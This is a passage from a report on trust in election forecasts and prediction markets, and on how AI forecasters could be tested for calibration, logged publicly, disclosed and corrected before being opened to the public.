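Trust also seems to depend on who admits the uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who did the research pointed out its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and the scientist as no less expert. Forecasters might therefore benefit from mentioning the limits of their own models before a rival does.

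### After a visible miss

Nevada was the only state in the 2022 study where the site's favoured candidate lost. The researchers estimated that trust among participants there was 0.28 points lower than it would have been after a correct forecast. The drop is small, but the estimate is based on one state, where few of the 884 returning participants lived, and on a race for governor that most Americans weren't following.

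In the simulated elections, people also rated the websites higher after a correct forecast than after a miss, by about 0.34 points for the range bars. They did so even though the misses were no sign of a bad forecaster. Every participant saw two misses in ten elections, and the forecasts gave the favourites chances of 56% to 95%. If those forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about 2.5 favourites would lose on average. Showing the actual result as one of the outcomes in the original forecast didn't reliably help, and sometimes it lowered ratings. The researchers suspect that it reminded people of the miss.

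Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. But their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger and colleagues found that people relied on an unfamiliar algorithm about as much as on an unfamiliar human. After seeing both make errors, they relied on the algorithm less, unless it had shown that it could learn.

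News readers can't adjust the odds on a ticker, so the 2018 remedy of letting people adjust a forecast is better suited to chatbots and interactive sites. Showing that a system is learning is also a problem, because there may be nothing to learn when an 80% favourite loses. A forecaster who changes a sound model after every upset will probably make it worse.

Stating the uncertainty in advance seems to preserve trust in a forecast better than explaining a miss later. In the road-salting experiments, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act as the forecasts grew less accurate, but the effect was weaker among people who had seen the uncertainty. Those people made decisions with repeated feedback, though, while most voters see only a few election forecasts a decade.

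Partisanship affects trust before any result is known. In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (2020), Madson and Hillygus found that people rated a poll as more credible when most of its respondents agreed with them. In the 2022 study, Republicans trusted a forecast that favoured their candidate more than Democrats trusted one that favoured theirs. In the simulated elections, a website also benefited from predicting that a participant's preferred candidate would win, but less consistently than from being right. Better design is unlikely to remove this bias, since the single dotplot, one of the clearer displays, produced some of the largest partisan gaps.

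### How far the public trusts the numbers

Recent surveys of Americans give more information about whether people approve of betting on elections than about whether they believe the odds. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Sataua reports, 60% opposed election betting, including majorities of both parties, and 13% supported it. Kalshi called the poll biased and objected that it hadn't measured how familiar people were with the markets.

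Many people had little basis for an opinion about prediction markets in early 2026. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* reports that 42% had not heard of them in the March Ipsos poll, and that 61% thought betting on events was closer to gambling than to investing. Young men knew far more about them, and 42% of men aged 25 to 34 said they were familiar with the markets. In another 2026 survey, reported by Scripps News, about three-quarters of Republicans and of Democrats said they didn't trust the platforms to stop bad actors.

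A ranking of company reputations is more favourable. Axios' *Americans pledge trust in prediction markets and sportsbooks* (2026) reports that Polymarket came 45th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, ahead of Verizon, Ford and Disney. These results can all be true, because someone may admire a company, disapprove of election betting and still believe an 80% price. None of these questions measured whether people believe such prices.

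In the 2022 study, distrust of polls or their sources was the most common reason people gave for distrusting the forecast, although it appeared in only 8% of comments.

Surveys about AI usually ask about the technology in general. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet about two-thirds of workers who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it, which suggests that what people say about trusting AI is a poor guide to how they use it. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about three-quarters of Americans were open to AI playing at least a small role in weather forecasting, but this is little evidence of whether they would believe its election odds.

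### Raising trust and matching it to accuracy

More trust in a forecast is an improvement only if the forecast is accurate enough to justify it. Trust matches accuracy when people rely heavily on good forecasters and lightly on bad ones, and an experiment can test this only if its forecasts vary in accuracy.

Most research on displays doesn't test whether people trust better forecasts more. The four displays of 2022 all used one model, which correctly predicted the winner in 32 of 33 states. For the simulated elections, the researchers chose forecasts of similar quality, and they say testing how people judge quality would need a different design. The BBC experiment and the COVID-19 studies measured whether a range lowers trust, not whether people trust a precise number more than an imprecise one. A dotplot that raises trust in a good model would probably also raise trust in a made-up one.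 The 2022 site had no track record when it opened, yet 42% of the comments about it before the election expressed trust.

One experiment by van der Bles and colleagues showed people either the original range for unemployment, a range half as wide or a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Trust was slightly higher with the narrower range than with the original, but no lower with the wider one. People apparently noticed that there was a range but didn't judge how wide it was.

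The top of the COVID-19 forecast's range was nearly three times the bottom, yet people who saw the range rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw no range. Ranges may not reduce trust partly because readers don't take them in. A journalist can help by saying whether a range is wide for that kind of forecast, which readers are unlikely to know.

Experiments that varied the accuracy of AI advice found that people are slow to revise their view of how accurate a system is. Elections provide very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so readers need someone else to compile its record. A useful experiment would offer people two forecasters with identical displays, one calibrated and one overconfident, and test whether a chart of each one's past results makes people more likely to choose the calibrated one.

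### One sentence about 80% odds, written three ways

On the morning of Brazil's runoff, a news site could have written, "Bolsonaro has an 80% chance of winning today, according to betting markets." The sentence is short and names a source, but it leaves readers to guess how close the vote is and makes the number sound like an established fact. Each version below fixes a different problem.

**"Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket give Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning, which means they would expect him to lose 20 out of 100 races like this one."** This wording makes clear whose estimate it is and that the 100 refers to similar races. It also mentions that he could lose, which may make a loss easier to imagine and the forecaster easier to judge fairly if he does lose. It doesn't show whether 80% is a good estimate, so it helps people understand the odds but not decide how much to trust them.

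**"Traders give Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning, although the final Datafolha poll has him only two points ahead, at 51% to 49%."** This sentence puts the vote share beside the win probability, the format with the best evidence for elections. It should stop most readers from expecting a landslide, and it shows them that the race is much closer in the poll than the odds might suggest. Vincent similarly suggests that newsrooms explain prediction markets by comparing them with polls, which are already familiar to people.

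**"Bolsonaro is the favourite but could well lose: traders put his chance at about 80%, while the final poll alone suggests about 60%."** This version combines words with numbers and gives readers a reason to doubt the 80% before the result is known. It is the only version that addresses the accuracy of the odds, but it takes the most work, because somebody in the newsroom has to convert the poll into a probability. The 60% also assumes that Brazilian polls miss by about as much as American ones. Readers might think the two figures are independent, although the traders had seen the poll. A newsroom that can't do the conversion should use the version with the poll result, which needs only two published numbers.

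## What should be checked before an AI forecaster is opened to the public?

Somebody has to check an AI forecaster before readers and newsrooms rely on it, because a clear display can't correct an inaccurate forecast. Public release has already begun. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in July 2026 anyone could open an account with the forecasting company FutureSearch and get about four free forecasts, while its rival Preseen had a waiting list.

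### The case for release and the case for waiting

Public AI forecasts answer questions that nobody would otherwise forecast. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It answered 7% in five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these numbers until 2040, but before public AI forecasters existed, someone reading about a charity that hopes to end the common cold could not have got an estimate like this.

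Forecasts can also hold public figures to account. When Donald Trump declared victory on election night in 2020, the Washington Post's live model showed that many votes were still uncounted. CJR's *Predictive journalism* (2022), a report from the Tow Center, argues that if journalists don't publish evidence-based forecasts, pundits will meet the demand with guesses.

Experts' forecasts need checking too. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, adjusts these forecasts because they have tended to be too pessimistic. In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the group printed AI forecasts beside human ones. Forecasters on Metaculus predicted that experts would rate American democracy at 51 out of 100 by the end of the year, and two AI systems forecast 56. Readers will soon be able to see which forecast was closer.

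One reason to delay release is the way people use forecasts. Morris told CJR that publishing win probabilities gives people "something to play with" and degrades part of the political process. An AI system may make this worse if people believe it too easily. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that users tend to trust calibrated-looking numbers more than they should. Alexander expects people who would dismiss a human's 11% as falsely precise to accept it from a machine. Alexander considers this an advantage because good forecasts would be taken seriously, but it is one only on questions where the system is accurate.

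The value of opening an AI forecaster to the public depends largely on what people would use without it. Even a mediocre forecast may be better than a guess in a House district with no polls and few traders. In a presidential race, readers already have polls, models and markets, and an AI forecast that repeats them adds no new evidence but makes the sources appear to agree more. Keeping a tested system private also leaves people with untested chatbots. The best policy is probably to open a forecaster one subject at a time, as it passes the checks for each.

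### Testing each subject separately

An overall score can hide poor accuracy on one subject. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their average forecast error was 0.051 on elections and 0.114 on companies. GPT-5.5 was clearly the best on elections, but on companies all four were within about 0.002 of one another. Company questions may be harder, so the higher error doesn't prove that the models are worse at them. But a reader who knew only a model's election score would expect it to be far more accurate on companies than it was.

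Good calibration doesn't always carry over to new questions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard methods for correcting a model's probabilities made its calibration worse on 3,208 Kalshi questions from outside the original data. The paper's own method kept the model well calibrated on those questions, so a company has to test whether its own forecaster's calibration carries over.

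Suppose a system has given an 80% chance to 50 events on one subject, and 34 of them happened. If the system is well calibrated, the expected number is 40. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation around that number, is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.83.

The result of 34 is 6 below the expected 40, or 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce 34 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the system is probably overconfident.

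Now suppose the forecaster has made only ten such forecasts and seven came true. The success rate is almost the same, 70% instead of 68%. But the expected number of successes is 8 and the standard error is 1.26, so the result is only 0.8 standard errors below expectation. A well-calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer 32% of the time by chance.

Passing a test this small proves little. Suppose the events a system puts at 80% happen only 60% of the time. If a checker rejects only results that a well-calibrated system would produce less than 5% of the time, the overconfident system would still pass a ten-question test 63% of the time. The table shows roughly how many independent forecasts at 80% a checker needs for a four-in-five chance of catching an overconfident system.

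| How often the "80%" events really happen | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 140 |
| 75% | 530 |

Related questions, such as races decided on the same night, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. In the 50-question example, even a correlation of 0.05 between each pair of outcomes (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical) would raise the standard error to 5.3, so the shortfall of 6 would be only 1.1 standard errors.

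Testing many subjects also produces false alarms. A company that tests five probability bands in each of ten subjects runs 50 checks. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly calibrated system will fail at least one 92% of the time. The company should therefore choose its probability bands before it sees the results and treat one failure as a reason to collect more forecasts. When it publishes a calibration chart, it can add the range described in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), which contains 90% of the curves that a calibrated forecaster would produce. Readers can then see which departures from calibration are larger than chance would usually produce.

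Scoring an AI forecaster by subject is difficult mainly because it takes many questions. The Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in spring 2026 scored 297 questions over about three months, but they covered 17 subjects, an average of about 17 questions per subject. Companies that advertise one overall score may also be reluctant to publish their scores in weak subjects.

### Rare and new kinds of question

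Some questions will never have enough past cases to check forecasts against. The United States would need more than 500 years to hold 140 presidential elections. Forecasts of very unlikely events are also hard to check. Consider a system that gives 30 events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. That result has a 74% probability if 1% was right and a 40% probability if the true chance was 3%, so it favours the system's forecast by less than two to one.

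Alexander ran into this problem when he asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with monitoring of data centres. FutureSearch said 1% and Preseen said 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad in an article about other people ignoring forecasts. He may have been engaging in wishful thinking, but the systems had no track record on such questions that could have proved him wrong.

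If an AI forecaster hasn't been tested on a type of question, the company could label those forecasts as untested, say how many similar questions the system has answered, and keep the forecasts out of headlines. This would be preferable to refusing the questions, because the forecasts may be better than anything else available.

### Testing only on questions the model can't have seen

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that this makes systems look better than they are, because a model may have read about the outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 Federal Reserve statement. The model doesn't need to infer that inflation is about to rise if its training data included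 news from 2022.

Search tools can leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, many of the results were about American politics, although the date gained that association from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The choice of question can also give away the answer. If a question written in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and the answer is already known, it must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

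Before opening an AI forecaster to the public, the company should record its forecasts on open questions and check them once the outcomes are known. A system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and a forecast about next year takes a year to test. By then the company may have replaced the model. It could test the new version on questions that resolve soon and show the old version's results on longer-range ones, clearly labelled as the old version's.

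This rule needn't delay a good system for long, though companies in a hurry will object to it. In May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) noted that every outside claim that bots had matched the best humans was based on past questions. Within months, live tests showed that the best systems were close to the level of the best humans.

### A public log

A company can advertise its successes and leave out its misses unless it publishes every forecast. A useful log records the exact question, the rules for settling it, the probability, the date, the model version and eventually the result. Companies withdraw old models, so without the version nobody can tell which model made the forecasts.

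*We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) shows both why a public log is valuable and how easily it can go wrong. Habib founded World Monitor, a site that publishes AI forecasts about politics and economics, and in July posted its scores, including unflattering ones. Habib withdrew the scores after an audit in October found that the site had counted some forecasts more than once, recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, and scored some forecasts using a later probability instead of the one first published. Without a public log, outsiders would have had nothing to check. The case also suggests that an outside body should keep a copy of each original forecast and do the scoring.

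A second example is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which gives the dates of the forecasts and leaves settled and cancelled questions on the page. One system made its forecasts on 16 June and another made some as late as 27 July, so six weeks of news may explain part of any difference between them.

Storing a log is easy, but writing questions precise enough to settle is slow work. A chatbot company also can't publish its users' private questions, but it could ask its system a fixed set of public questions every week and log the answers.

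Companies that trade on their own forecasts are likely to object most strongly to publishing them immediately. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and immediate publication would give away that advantage. Such a company could deposit its forecasts with an outsider and publish them once the questions are settled. If it publishes a forecast earlier, it should disclose any bet it holds on the question, because it could profit when the published number moves the price.

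### Stating the sources

Because AI forecasts often repeat market prices, the label should state whether the system used them and, if so, their date. Better still, the company could also publish a forecast made without them. If the forecast is 79% with the market price and 58% without it, readers can see that the price raised it by 21 percentage points.

Paleka and colleagues point out that other people's forecasts can reach a model through its training data or search results, so the company would have to filter the model's searches as well as leave the market price out of its instructions. The company should also check that every source the model cites exists, which would have caught the invented news links on Polymarket.

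Running a forecast twice roughly doubles its cost, which is minor at $8 a question. Companies that say their methods are trade secrets can still describe the search services and models they use, as the maker of the bot that won the spring Metaculus tournament did without releasing its code. Readers rarely need more detail than that.

### Deciding in advance when to give no number

During the 2020 count, the Washington Post published its live forecast for a state only after at least one county had fully reported. It also tested what the model would have predicted at the same stage in each of the previous five elections. The model failed this check in Nevada and Arizona, so the Post published no forecast there, although editors were interested. Lenny Bronner, who built the model, told CJR that the team had set its criteria early so that nobody would have to improvise on the night.

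An AI forecaster needs similar rules because it will otherwise give a number for any question. It should decline to forecast when a question has no clear way to be settled or when its search finds nothing relevant. Replying "not enough information" would avoid a 50% that could mean either even odds or a lack of evidence.

CJR also suggests not predicting a politician's death, or events that depend on one person's decision, such as whether a dictator will invade a neighbour. The first rule is reasonable as a matter of decency. The second seems too strict, since people living near the border have good reason to want the odds. Publishing the odds with a warning that the system has little record of predicting such decisions would serve them better than withholding the forecast.

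Refusing to forecast annoys customers, who may get an answer from a rival's chatbot instead. A company might also refuse hard questions to protect its score, so the public log should include refusals.

### When publishing can change the result

Some forecasts alter the events they describe, and this can go unnoticed when the forecaster has a good calibration record. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game where an AI system predicted whether they would take one box or two. When it always predicted two, players' choices moved towards the prediction, so the system's accuracy rose although the system had not improved. The players were reacting to predictions about their own choices, so the effect on an election could be much weaker.

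*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the opposite case. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast of 90% would then prevent the outbreak and a forecast of 10% would allow it, so no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can publish two forecasts, a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government then chooses distancing, and both forecasts remain correct.

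Paired forecasts suit questions where one identifiable decision matters, though AI systems have been weaker on conditional questions. Paired forecasts work less well for elections, where millions of voters may react. A company could stop updating its public election forecast once voting begins, much as the Post showed its live model only after a state's polls had closed. Early voting complicates this, because it can start weeks before election day.

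Holding back a forecast denies people information when they most want it. Micah Cohen, then managing editor of FiveThirtyEight, told CJR that the job was to give people better information and that "everybody gets to make their own decision." This argument is strong when the forecast is sound and voters can find it easily, but weaker when the forecast is untested or reaches mainly one party's supporters.

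### Corrections and reuse

In 2020 The Economist fixed a bug in its presidential model and added a note to its methods article, explaining that Joe Biden's chances of winning the popular vote and the Electoral College had each fallen by about two points. That was good practice, but few people who had seen the old numbers elsewhere would have read the note. Morris, who worked on the model, told CJR that there were probably hundreds of articles a day about the main forecasts and polling averages.

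Pollsters have a stricter standard for correcting errors. Their main professional body in the United States, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), revised its code of ethics in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) commits members to make good-faith efforts to send corrections to everyone who was shown an error, and to correct public errors in a forum as similar as possible to the original.

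An AI company could keep a list of the outlets that receive its forecasts and automatically send them every correction. It should correct software bugs, invented sources and wrongly settled questions, but not an 80% forecast just because the favourite lost.

News organisations that license the forecasts could agree to print each forecast's date and model version, state whether it used market prices, and run corrections. CJR recommends that forecasters supply a guide on how to write about each prediction. Forecasters and news organisations should also publish who pays whom, which the exchanges and their media partners have often failed to do.

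The supplier's terms should cover only the facts an outlet must include. Editors may reasonably object if the terms also cover headlines or tone. The terms would bind only outlets with a contract, and anyone else could still repeat a number from a screenshot.

### Which existing codes apply?

The polling codes cover surveys of people, so they don't apply to a company that publishes AI probabilities for events. But much of AAPOR's disclosure list is easy to adapt to AI forecasts.

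| What a pollster discloses | What an AI forecaster could disclose |
|---|---|
| Who paid for the poll and who ran it | Who built the system, who pays to distribute it, and any bets they hold |
| Exact questions, including instructions to chatbots | Exact question, settlement rules and instructions to the model |
| Dates of the interviews | Date of the forecast and of its newest information |
| Number of people who answered | Number of settled forecasts on the same subject |
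| Weighting method | Any adjustment to the final number, and any use of market prices |
| What AI did and how people checked it | Which steps a person checked |

Under the new code, members may not call data a "poll" or "survey" if an AI system generated it, and they must identify any AI-generated respondents. A member who asked eight chatbots to answer as voters, as Voting Monitor did, couldn't report the result as a poll.

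The international polling association WAPOR and the British Polling Council also expect pollsters to disclose their methods, but neither wrote its code for event forecasts. Such codes depend on pollsters choosing to join, and Vincent notes that nobody needs a federal licence to run polls in the United States. AAPOR (2026) condemned the Median Strategies fakes in August, after the firm had confessed, and Wedgewood's invented polls stayed in the averages for another two months.

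Weather services offer the closest working model. *Verification of National Weather Service forecasts of maximum/minimum temperature* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) reports that the US National Weather Service had by then routinely scored its public forecasts for about 30 years. The World Meteorological Organization is extending this practice to AI. Its *Artificial intelligence* calls rigorous verification essential before a weather service uses an AI system operationally. It also warns that AI may do worse in rare events, and it keeps human experts responsible for evaluating the output and national services in charge of public warnings.

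These standards already apply to AI weather models in national services, but not to companies that sell election odds. No public agency scores those companies' forecasts, either.

Newsrooms could apply the same requirements without waiting for a regulator by refusing to quote any AI forecaster without a public log. RealClearPolitics kept Wedgewood out with a similar rule. Newcomers could build a record in public forecasting tournaments, which already accept them.
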